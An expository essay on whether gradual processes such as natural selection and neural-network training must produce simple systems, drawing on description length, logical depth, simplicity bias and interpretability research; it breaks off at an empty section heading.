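# How a system arises, how complex it can be, and whether learned systems can be explained

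## What counts as a gradual process, a complex system and an explanation

Evolution by natural selection and the training of neural networks both produce intricate systems without anyone designing the parts. Each is a gradual process, meaning a procedure that changes a system in many small steps and keeps the changes that help. The product is the resulting system, such as an organism, an evolved circuit or a trained network. Both procedures can be written down in about a page. This raises two questions for biology and the theory of computation, whether the products must therefore be simple too and, if they are not, whether people can explain them. These questions now also matter in practice to anyone who relies on a neural network.

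Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can read every number inside a trained network exactly and repeat any experiment on it perfectly, and still not know how it does its task, because no human specified how it should do it. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to find this out by looking for the network's mechanisms, the parts and interactions inside it that bring about a given behaviour.

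### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection occurs when members of a population differ in inherited ways that affect how many offspring they leave. Variants that leave more offspring become more common, while mutations, mostly copying errors in DNA, keep supplying new variants. Even a small advantage is enough for a variant to spread. If one bacterium in a hundred carries a mutation that gives it 1 per cent more descendants per generation than the rest, carriers will make up half of a large population after about 460 generations, and later mutations then build on the altered form.

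Gradient descent works on a single network. A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many simple units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's output counts in the next unit's input. Training starts from random weights. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss turns the gap between its answer and the right one into a single number. The training program then calculates, for every weight, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone grew a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. In the notation of Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, put into words, each weight then changes as follows:

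new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that engineers choose in advance. A simple network might have two inputs, each with a weight of 1. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, so for the inputs 1 and 2 it outputs 3. If the correct output is 5 and the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 4. The slopes are −4 for the first weight and −8 for the second, so increasing either weight lowers the loss, and increasing the second lowers it faster. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights become 1.2 and 1.4, the output becomes 4 and the loss drops to 1. Another step gives weights of 1.3 and 1.6, an output of 4.5 and a loss of 0.25. Training a large network applies the same arithmetic to billions of weights, usually in a version called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random sample of the data at each step.

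Possible future benefits do not guide either procedure. The slopes describe the loss only near the current weights, and a mutation spreads or dies out because of its present effects, regardless of what it might have made possible later.

Gradient descent and selection differ in how they find an improvement. Gradient descent calculates a direction and moves all the weights at once. Selection has no slopes to follow and can only test variants. One can imitate selection in the two-weight network by adding small random numbers to the weights and keeping the result if the loss goes down. Weights of 0.9 and 1.2 give an answer of 3.3 and lower the loss to 2.89, so they are kept, while weights of 1.1 and 0.8 raise the loss to 5.29 and are discarded.

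Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that training a network by random changes follows the path of gradient descent, averaged over many runs and in the limit of very small changes. Single runs scatter around that path. In their scheme, the program changes every weight slightly at random. It always keeps a change that lowers the loss, and sometimes keeps one that raises it, with a probability that shrinks as the increase in loss grows. This method is slower than gradient descent. In a network with a million weights, a random step is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and typically changes the loss by only about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length.

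The proof covers one network with a fixed loss. Whitelam and colleagues add that schemes with communicating populations, or with mutations that rewire the network, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Biological evolution has counterparts of both, and what counts as an improvement keeps changing with the environment. A result about training therefore does not automatically hold for organisms, or vice versa.

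### Description length, logical depth and structural complexity

Scientists have no agreed definition of a complex system. In *Measuring complexity*, Wiesner and Ladyman (2019) argue that a single number cannot capture complexity, because complexity is a collection of features and not every complex system has all of them. For the products of gradual processes, it is enough to distinguish three senses of complexity.

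Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the size of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A million zeros have a tiny description length because a one-line loop can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a description length of nearly a million bits, because with no pattern to exploit, the program has to contain the whole record. Switching to another programming language changes the length by no more than a fixed amount. The physicist Charles Bennett concludes in *Complexity in the Universe* that description length is best thought of as a measure of randomness. In a genome, it reflects what he calls "frozen accidents", features that could just as well have evolved differently.

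Bennett's preferred measure is logical depth, the time a near-shortest program takes to output the object. A string of zeros and a string of coin tosses are both shallow, because a program of about minimal size outputs either one quickly. Depth is supposed to capture the evidence an object carries of an eventful history, which age alone does not supply. An old rock is shallow if a computer could simulate its ageing quickly, but a fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the result of a long evolution. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) gives the exact definition, in which an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. It follows that no fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one.

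A system's structural complexity depends on how many different parts it has and how much each part's working depends on the others. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, used roughly this definition when he called a system complex if it has "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". Even someone who knows all the parts of such a system and the laws of their interaction cannot easily work out what the whole will do.

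The toy system Rule 30 is simple in some of these senses and probably complex in another. It is a cellular automaton, in which a fixed rule produces each new row of black and white cells from the last. A new cell is black if, of the three cells above it, the left one is black and the other two are white, or the left one is white and at least one of the others is black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first four rows from a single black cell are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The first billion rows have a tiny description length, because the rule, the starting cell and the number of rows determine them completely. Structural complexity is also low, at least if one counts kinds of part, because all the cells are alike.

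Yet the pattern may well be deep. The column under the starting cell looks random. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reported that it does not become periodic in the first billion steps, and offered a prize for settling whether it ever does. The obvious way to find its millionth entry is to fill in hundreds of billions of cells above it. Rule 90 makes a new cell black when exactly one of its upper-left and upper-right neighbours is black. It is just as short to describe, but it produces a regular pattern of nested triangles, and a simple formula gives the colour of any cell directly. Bennett makes the same point about depth with the second million digits of pi, which look random and come from a short, slow program, though he had not proved that there is no short, fast one.

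Bennett imagines replacing every chance event in the history of the Earth with the output of a small program that generates random-looking numbers. The resulting organisms would have a very short description, but they would be about as deep as real ones, and their organs would depend on each other just as much. An argument that a product must have a short description therefore does not show how deep or structured the product is.

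Nobody can calculate description length or depth exactly for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program. But the length of any program that outputs the object is an upper limit on the object's description length. For a trained network, the training code together with its data and random choices is such a program.

### Four things people mean by an explanation

People often want a compact explanation, which is an account that is far shorter than the system, readable by a person, and still able to predict what the system does. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, illustrate this with tic-tac-toe. The game can be played in 255,168 ways, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has such a list for Go, though writers of instructional books have long tried to produce one. Being short is not enough to make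 something an explanation. A zip file is shorter than the document inside it but, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, not obviously easier to understand.

An account may also be complete and very long, provided a machine can use it. The list of weights is complete, but one can only use it to run the network. A more useful account would let a program work out things that sample runs may miss, such as how often the network does something very rare. A mathematical proof can likewise be very long and still be checked by computer. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's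 attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages.

A high-level description predicts behaviour while ignoring most of the detail. Physicists, for example, describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking individual molecules. Such a description can reveal nothing about the mechanism. Someone who knows that a program sorts lists can predict every output without knowing which sorting method it uses. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish accounts that match only a network's outputs from accounts that also match its intermediate steps, and they want mechanistic interpretability to aim for the second kind. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the success with gases will carry over to brains. Molecules are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and have a memory that goes back to the animal's birth.

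Finally, one can explain a system by how it came about. Simon distinguished state descriptions, such as blueprints, from process descriptions, such as recipes. A state description of a circle is the set of points at an equal distance from a centre, while a process description says how to draw one with a compass. For a neural network, the process description is the shorter of the two. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that training then fills it with millions of weights. Knowing the procedure does not guarantee that one understands how it produces the result. Stein and Raidl cite a case in which the same network learned or failed to learn depending on one parameter of the distribution from which its starting weights were drawn, and engineers mostly find good settings by trial and error.

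### Two separate questions

Whether a simple gradual process must produce a simple system is a separate question from whether anyone can explain the system if it is complex. All four combinations of answers are possible.

The triangles of Rule 90 are simple, and a formula explains them. A long string from a cryptographic random-number generator is also simple in the sense that it has a short description, consisting of the generator and a short key. But if the generator is sound, nobody who has only the string can find that description in a reasonable time, and Bennett calls such objects cryptic.

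An airliner is complex in structure, with a vast number of parts, but engineers can explain it well because it divides into modules. These are groups of parts that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest, so an engineer can study an engine without tracing every wire in the cabin. Simon saw no law requiring a description to be as cumbersome as the thing it describes. He also warned that we might largely fail to understand complex systems that lack this kind of layered order. An extreme case of the fourth combination is a network that has memorised a million photographs with labels chosen by coin toss. Its weights have to store the list of labels, and no full account of its answers can be much shorter than that list.

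Researchers disagree about how complex organisms and trained networks are. Some argue that a simple procedure can put only a limited amount of information into its product. Others point to a simplicity bias, the tendency of evolution and training to produce outcomes with short descriptions. A third group disagrees with both and holds that small steps, given enough time, can build systems as intricate as any other.

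Optimists expect evolved and trained systems to be orderly enough for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture a version of this, which they think must be true for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, but leave the arguments for it to others. Pessimists think that learned systems contain too much detail for any short explanation, or that they are computationally irreducible, meaning that nothing can predict them faster than running them. Another group would accept long explanations and hopes to find them while the system is being trained. Lillicrap and Kording recommend explaining the training process rather than the trained system, at least for now, and advise neuroscientists to study how the brain learns before studying how it works.

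## How much information a simple process can put into its product

One can argue that a trained network must be simple because its training code is so short. A deterministic computation uses only its program and its input, so its output cannot contain more information than they do. This is a theorem when information is measured by description length, and it applies to every network trained on a computer.

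### The bound on trained weights

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the general inequality. If K is description length, x is any input and f is any program, then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

To prove this, we join the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f, with a few fixed lines of code that pass the output of the first to the second. The joined program prints f(x), so the shortest program for f(x) is no longer than the joined one. The constant c is the length of the fixed lines.

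In training, f is the training code, including settings such as the learning rate. The input x consists of the data and a seed, a short number from which a pseudorandom generator calculates all the "random" choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. This gives

description length of the weights ≤ training code + data + seed + c

with the data compressed as far as possible. The same limit applies to the function that the network computes, apart from a few more lines of code, since anyone who has the weights can run the network.

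A small seed can make a large difference to the length of a network's description. If engineers chose the starting weights by tossing coins instead, the network would have a very long description before it had learned anything. Ordinary compression software cannot distinguish the two cases because it does not detect that pseudorandom numbers come from a seed. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) argues that compressing a network's weights gives poor estimates of its complexity because the weights retain randomness from initialization and training. No general method can remove this randomness. The function the network computes may still be simple, and *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) cites evidence that networks with random weights tend to compute functions with short descriptions.

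One can bound a network's information content even without a training procedure. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) considers drawing random weights until a network fits all the training examples. The seed and the number of draws identify that network. If one draw in 2^1,000 succeeds, the number of draws takes about 1,000 bits to write down. The search would take longer than the age of the universe, but running time doesn't affect description length.

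### A language model and a Go network

Listing the 100 billion weights of a language model, at 16 bits each, takes 1.6 trillion bits. If the model learns from 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), and a good compressor gets each token down to 3 bits, the data contribute 30 trillion bits. The code and the seed add a negligible amount. The bound is therefore about nineteen times the length of the list, so it doesn't rule out any setting of the weights. It is consistent with Lillicrap and Kording's view that the detail of the world makes such networks incompressible.

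AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, is a very different case because it learned the board game Go without any human games. Starting from random weights, the program played against itself and trained its network to predict each game's winner and the moves that a look-ahead search selected. The larger version played 29 million games in 40 days. Those games do not count as data in the bound, because the program produced them itself.

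This version has about 46 million weights, nearly all of them in 78 layers with 9 × 256 × 256 weights each. At 32 bits per weight, they take up almost 1.5 billion bits. The other side of the inequality covers a seed, the rules of Go (which fit on a page), and code that, according to Lillicrap and Kording, takes up a few computer screens. That code relies on software libraries, so a generous allowance for the complete program would be a megabyte, or 8 million bits. The bound is therefore less than a fifth of a bit per weight.

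The original run was spread over many machines, and chance differences in timing probably affected the exact weights. A rerun that did everything in a fixed order should produce a network of about the same strength, and the bound would hold exactly for that network.

Finzi and colleagues raise the same puzzle about AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess. Standard information theory appears to imply that such a system has learned little or no information, a conclusion they describe as "clearly missing the mark".

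Nobody can read those millions of weights and say why the network prefers one move to another. To use the short program to find out how the network will respond to an unfamiliar position, someone would have to repeat the 40 days of training and then run the network. That is far slower than running the existing network, and it does not reveal which patterns on the board matter or where the network will blunder. The argument from origin correctly shows that AlphaGo Zero's weights have a short description, but such a description does not explain the weights or guarantee that anyone can understand them.

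### What the short description leaves out

Bennett's logical depth is meant to measure the missing quantity, which is the work of running the program. Under his slow-growth law, no fast deterministic process can make a shallow object deep. According to *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, a fast process with random steps can do so only with low probability.

The law holds because attaching the fast process to any fast program for the starting object gives a fast program for the product. If the product is deep, this combined program must be much longer than it needs to be. The process is short, so nearly all of the excess length must come from the program for the starting object. Every fast program for the starting object must therefore have this excess, which means the object was already deep.

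AlphaGo Zero began with a short program and pseudorandom weights that a computer can generate almost at once, so its starting point was shallow. If its final weights are deep, their depth must have come from the long computation that followed. Nobody has proved that they are deep, since some unknown short program might produce the same weights quickly. The law allows a simple process to build something deep if it runs long enough.

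Finzi and colleagues address the same gap by considering an observer with limited computing time. They take the shortest description of some data that such an observer can use, and divide it into a model and a remainder that the model cannot predict. They call the size of the model epiplexity and the size of the remainder time-bounded entropy. Running a pseudorandom generator raises time-bounded entropy, because nearly every bit of its output is unpredictable to an observer without enough time to find the seed.

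Researchers trained language models on cellular automata to test whether computation can create structure. Each model was given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under Rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under Rule 30 they made no progress, so the output was pure noise to them. Rule 54 gave a mixture, and the models kept finding more structure the longer they trained. The three rules are equally short and run for the same number of steps, so how much a limited observer can learn from the output depends on more than the length of the program.

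In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran Rule 30 for 4 steps on 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the model. Producing this data takes only the rule and an instruction to delete a few cells, but to predict it, the model has to infer the hidden cells from their effects. Epiplexity rose when a few cells were hidden, and the computation needed for the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. The researchers suspect that the best model for an observer with limited time can be larger than the program that generated the data, with no general limit on how much larger. They have not proved this, and their epiplexity values are estimates from training particular networks.

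*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the measure to language models that write their own exercises. A model has nothing left to learn from exercises that are too easy, and exercises that are too hard look like noise to it.

### The genome as a limit on inborn wiring

The same bound applies to the brain of a newborn animal. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compares the brain's wiring with the genome that has to specify it. The human genome has about 3 billion bases of 2 bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits, which is less than a gigabyte. The human brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, since 2^37 is roughly 10^11, so a list of all 10^14 connections takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times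 what the genome can hold. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck.

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome has ample room to list every one. Zador concludes that larger animals, whose genomes lack that room, must instead inherit rules for wiring. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would specify a grid of any size, though the resulting brain would have a very simple structure. His other example, the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, is just as short but takes an enormous amount of computation to carry out.

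The 3.7 × 10^15 bits are the length of a list of connections, and the wiring may have a far shorter description. *Constructive connectomics* (2022) makes this point about the mouse, whose naive list would take roughly 10 terabytes. Such a list can encode many wiring patterns that a growing brain could never produce. Besides the genome, the inputs include the machinery in the fertilised egg that reads it and chance events during growth, which add detail. Learning brings in information from the world, so the bottleneck limits only the inborn wiring.

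In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules can specify a network that works without further training. They gave every neuron in a large network a binary label. A much smaller network, which stood in for the genome, took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connection strengths, and used the small network's output as the large network's new starting point. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times.

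The digit network had 636,010 parameters and its "genome" had only 1,973, a 322-fold compression. The generated network classified 94 per cent of new digits correctly before any further training, compared with about 98 per cent for a fully trained network. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was 79 per cent. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so the positions of the weights mattered as well as their overall distribution. On a harder task with colour photographs, accuracy was 76 per cent with 92-fold compression, compared with 89 per cent after full training. A network for the video game BeamRider played almost perfectly from the start with about 3,500-fold compression.

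In the photograph task, the compressed networks started from a better position but then learned no faster. The method also steers the large network towards weights that a small one can generate, so the results show that compressible networks can perform well, but not how far an ordinary trained network would compress. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure also differs from biology by feeding what the large network has learned back into its genome.

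### How fast selection adds information

The genome is itself the product of a gradual process. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, proposes that organisms cannot be more complex than their selective environment, which corresponds to a learned system's training data. This limit is loose, because the environment of most species includes other evolving species. Several researchers have looked for a tighter limit in how fast selection can add information.

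Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured genetic information by how unlikely a genome would be to arise by chance. He estimated that higher animals have gained about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit he first published in 1995. If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the species can gain at most about log2(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. In a stable population, two of the N replace their parents. If there are four offspring, selection can discard half, which gives 1 bit. If there are 16, it can discard seven-eighths, which gives 3 bits. Worden counts only information that shows in bodies and behaviour. For example, a species gains one bit when it changes from an even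 mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue. Assuming that animal brains have evolved for 100 million generations and gained a tenth of a bit in each, he estimates that their design contains at most about 10 million bits.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999 and repeated it in a textbook chapter called "Why have sex?". In his model, as Worden describes it, a genome consists of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in every generation and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains roughly 1 bit per generation, but with sexual recombination it gains on the order of √G bits.

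A random genome of 100 million bits has 50 million good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000. Removing the less fit half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 4,000 bits. Recombination then restores most of the variation by mixing the survivors' genes, so selection can raise the average again by a similar amount.

Worden calls the assumption of additive fitness absurd. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all of its enzymes, so fitness is at least a product of many factors, and it is zero if any factor is zero. But multiplicative fitness alone does not justify his limit. If each good bit multiplies fitness by 1.01, the individuals with the most good bits are still the fittest, so removing the less fit half has the same effect as in MacKay's model. Worden's objection requires stronger interactions, in which a change helps only in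 combination with particular others. Such interactions exist in proteins and organs, but how much they slow evolution is an empirical question. Worden concedes that his proof is not rigorous.

In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much information selection can maintain. He assumed 1 bit of selection per generation in mammals and one copying error per 10^8 bases. He also assumed that every harmful mutation eventually causes one death, however slight the harm, a rule known as "one mutation, one death". Under these assumptions, selection could protect only about 10^8 bases against copying errors. At 2 bits per base, all the meaningful DNA in a human would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

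Yudkowsky's own simulation did not confirm this, and he added a warning to the post not to cite the calculation. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, the mistake was to assume that each death removes only one mutation. Individuals with many harmful mutations are more likely to die, so one death can remove many. In a calculation like MacKay's, selection can then remove about √G errors per generation from a genome of G bases, while copying adds G/10^8 new ones. The two balance when G is about 10^16, more than a million times the size of the human genome. This result assumes random mating and perfect elimination of the least fit, so it is not an estimate of what real animals can maintain, but it removes the basis for the 25-megabyte figure.

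Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes from what chance alone would give. The gain per generation cannot exceed the population size times the cost of selection, a measure of how unequally individuals reproduce, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. The limit holds for any form of selection, mutation and recombination, and covers information in bodies as well as in genes.

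Their analysis also explains why Kimura's and Worden's limits were so strict. In a population of 100 without selection, a new mutation has a 1 in 100 chance of spreading to everyone. Making this certain adds log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. If selection makes it certain in one generation by letting only the carrier reproduce, the cost of selection is also 6.6, or one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection changes the odds at a much lower cost and can add up to 100 bits per unit. Kimura and Worden missed this possibility because they treated evolution as deterministic. But the new limit is an upper bound, and does not show that real species gain information anywhere near that fast.

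The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He imagined a programmer whose code grows largely at random and who can choose only a limited number of bits. The random bits may still affect how the finished program works, because the chosen bits work together with them. Aaronson later realised that the 25-megabyte argument rested on copying errors, not the number of generations. His point does apply to estimates that multiply a rate by a number of generations, such as Worden's for the brain. Even if selection supplied only 10 million bits of the brain's design, how the brain works could depend on many more bits that arose by chance.

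## Do evolution and training favour simple solutions?

The bound on description length is too loose to show that a large language model must be simple. A second argument that evolution and training favour simple solutions relies on simplicity bias instead of a bound. On this view, complex outcomes are possible, but a random or gradual search will usually reach a simple one because there are many more ways to produce it.

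### Why simple outcomes come up more often

The effect appears even in a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The unit adds a constant to its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the two weights and the constant can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them always output 0, and four always output 1. The other 11 each compute a different function, such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1". A setting picked at random therefore has a 16 in 27 chance of giving a constant output, but only a 1 in 27 chance of computing any given one of the other 11 functions.

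Computer programs behave similarly. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with monkeys at typewriters. On a keyboard with M keys, a monkey has a 1 in M^1,000 chance of typing a given string of 1,000 digits. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, a 21-character program can print "01" 500 times, so the chance of getting that 1,000-digit string is at least 1 in M^21.

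Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a formula for fixed rules that turn inputs into outputs, such as the chemistry that folds a sequence of RNA into a shape:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−a K̃(x) − b)

P(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen input produces the output x, and ≲ means "approximately at most". K̃(x) is an estimate of the description length of x, usually from a compression program. The constants a and b depend on the rule but not on x. Without further information, the best guess for b is 0. An estimate of a is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs divided by the largest K̃ among them. For RNA sequences of 55 bases, a is about 0.32, so every ten extra bits of K̃(x) lower the upper bound on P(x) by a factor of about nine.

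The formula is based on a way of labelling outputs. Anyone who knows the rule can apply it to every possible input and list the outputs with their probabilities. They can then give shorter labels to more common outputs, as Morse code does with letters. An output that comes up once in 1,024 draws needs a label of about 11 bits. The rule and the label together describe the output, so if the rule is short, every common output has a short description, and any output without one must be rare.

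The argument fails if the rule is long. Dingle and colleagues showed this with a 32 × 32 table of random 1s and −1s that converts 32 input bits into 32 output bits. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the details of the table determined which, and they were not the simple ones. When the researchers filled the table by repeating one simple row, shifted by one place each time, simplicity bias appeared. The formula also requires many outputs, far more inputs than outputs, and a nonlinear rule that produces little pseudorandom output, because K̃ greatly overestimates the complexity of pseudorandom output. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that nobody has yet determined which systems show the bias.

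The formula gives only an upper bound on an output's probability, so a simple output can also be rare. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs, and since most inputs are complex, the combined probability of such outputs is limited. A more serious problem for the argument is that complex outputs may be so numerous that a random draw usually gives one, even though each is very unlikely.

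### Proteins, RNA and a yeast gene network

In evolution, the inputs are genomes and the outputs are the traits that develop from them. Selection can act only on variants that mutation has produced. Suppose a population has ten mutations per generation, and one mutation in a thousand produces a simple shape while one in a billion produces a complex one. The simple shape will appear about once every hundred generations, and the complex one about once every hundred million. The simple shape may have taken over before the complex one appears, even if the complex one would have worked better. Johnston and colleagues call this the arrival of the frequent.

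They looked for its effects in a database of 34,287 protein complexes, many of them clusters of several protein molecules. They measured a cluster's complexity by the smallest number of different contact surfaces it needs to assemble itself. A ring of six identical proteins needs only two, because the same pair of surfaces repeats around the ring. Among clusters of six, the most common arrangements were simple and highly symmetric, and symmetric arrangements made up a much larger share of these clusters than of all possible arrangements.

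Symmetric clusters might be common because they work better, so Johnston and colleagues tested whether the bias alone could produce the pattern. They simulated the evolution of flat shapes made of square tiles, with genomes that specified which sides stick together. All shapes of 16 tiles had the same fitness, and shapes of other sizes had lower fitness. Of the 13,079,255 possible shapes of 16 tiles, only 17 look the same after a quarter turn, but these made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over a population. The shapes' frequencies closely followed those in a sample of 100 million random genomes, which involved no selection. The link between simplicity and frequency was also similar when each shape had a random fitness. However, no version of the simulation included a task that only a complicated shape could perform.

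RNA molecules allow a more direct comparison with nature. Sequences of 30 bases can fold into about 3 million patterns. The 40,554 natural sequences of this length in a database fold into 17,603 of them, and the common patterns tend to be simple. A pattern's frequency in the database correlated with its frequency among random sequences at 0.71. For sequences of 100 bases, with the patterns grouped into broad types, the correlation was 0.92. Random sampling therefore predicts much of what is in the database, though selection still plays a role.

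The gene network was a published model of the cell cycle in budding yeast, with 60 equations and 156 chemical parameters. Johnston and colleagues ran it with 5 million random sets of parameter values and recorded how the concentration of one important molecular complex rose and fell. Simple curves were by far the most frequent, and the curve of ordinary yeast was both the simplest and the most frequent. This is weaker evidence than the RNA comparison, because each parameter was set to between a quarter and twice its value for ordinary yeast, which may have favoured the ordinary curve.

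Evidence from whole bodies is scarce. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports simplicity bias in biomorphs, the branching figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins devised as a toy model of development. It predicts that clear evidence from real development will be harder to find. Johnston and colleagues think the bias may be weak in traits that many genes affect. They also suggest that simple parts tolerate mutations better and so can take on new functions more easily, which would help evolution combine them into complex organisms. A bias towards simple proteins would then make complex animals more likely.

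### Random and trained networks

For a neural network, the inputs to the rule are the weights, and the output is the function that the network computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied networks with seven inputs and one output, all either 0 or 1, and two layers of 40 units in between. Seven inputs can take 128 combinations of values, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. When the weights were set at random, some functions came up again and again, and the most probable ones were all highly compressible. If all functions were equally likely, even 10 billion random settings would almost certainly never give the same function twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that the probabilities span 39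 orders of magnitude.

Some property other than this bias could still explain why trained networks work well. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether the bias is responsible by changing its strength. They used ten-layer networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function (the formula that converts a unit's summed input into its output). In tanh networks, the bias weakens as the spread of the starting weights increases.

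Mingard and colleagues trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training answers perfectly, and picking one of them at random does no better on the test than guessing. Networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors than networks with a spread of 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

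Even with a spread of 8, the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of description length, and this bias is too weak to offset that growth. At a spread of 1, each extra bit roughly halves a function's probability, which cancels the doubling, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Even strongly biased networks therefore do not usually compute something simple before training. The bias keeps the far more numerous complex functions from taking up nearly all the probability, and the training data then determine which functions remain possible.

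The trained networks reached simple and complex functions about as often as would be expected from drawing random weights until a set fitted the data. This suggests that the bias towards simple functions comes mainly from the network's design and that gradient descent preserves it. Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns for images of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Adding layers or increasing the spread of the initial weights made the networks worse at classifying new images. When the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target function more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank. They add that gradient descent can introduce other useful biases, which probably account for much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4.

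### What training fits first

Simplicity bias also affects the order in which a network learns. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which networks first learned how the averages of the classes differ, then how pairs of features vary together, and later the relationships among three or more features.

Language models follow a similar order. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 training snapshots of models with three architectures and 14 million to 12 billion weights. They compared the probabilities that each model assigned to words in real sentences with those from n-gram tables, which record how often a word follows the n − 1 words before it. Early in training, the models' predictions mostly reflected how common each word was. The predictions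 then came to resemble the tables for pairs of words, and later those for longer sequences of up to five words, while their resemblance to the tables for shorter sequences declined. This decline was greater in larger models.

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) tested the order in which transformers learn relationships among tokens. They used altered copies of a text that preserved only the relationships among a limited number of tokens. Their models stopped improving on relationships among a few tokens while still learning those among many, so they learned the simple relationships first and then went on to more complex ones.

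Michaelov and colleagues could explain up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' word probabilities with word frequency, n-gram tables and similarity of meaning. This doesn't show that the models are simple, because the explanation has a very long description. Although the rule for using an n-gram table is short, a table of all five-word sequences in a large collection of text is enormous.

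The learning order may have another cause. Biderman and colleagues point out that training might favour patterns that are frequent in the data, and that in nature these might happen to be simple. Pairs of words, for instance, recur far more often than sequences of five. Research on grammar also suggests that the data matter. A model can choose between "is" and "are" by using the nearest noun, which is a rule based on word order, or by finding the subject, which requires a grasp of the sentence's nested structure. An earlier analysis held that language models favour nested rules because these are simpler. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) objects that models learn nested rules later than rules based on word order, and in some training runs do not learn them reliably at all. It argues that the training data determine which kind of rule the bias favours.

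### Complex data and other architectures

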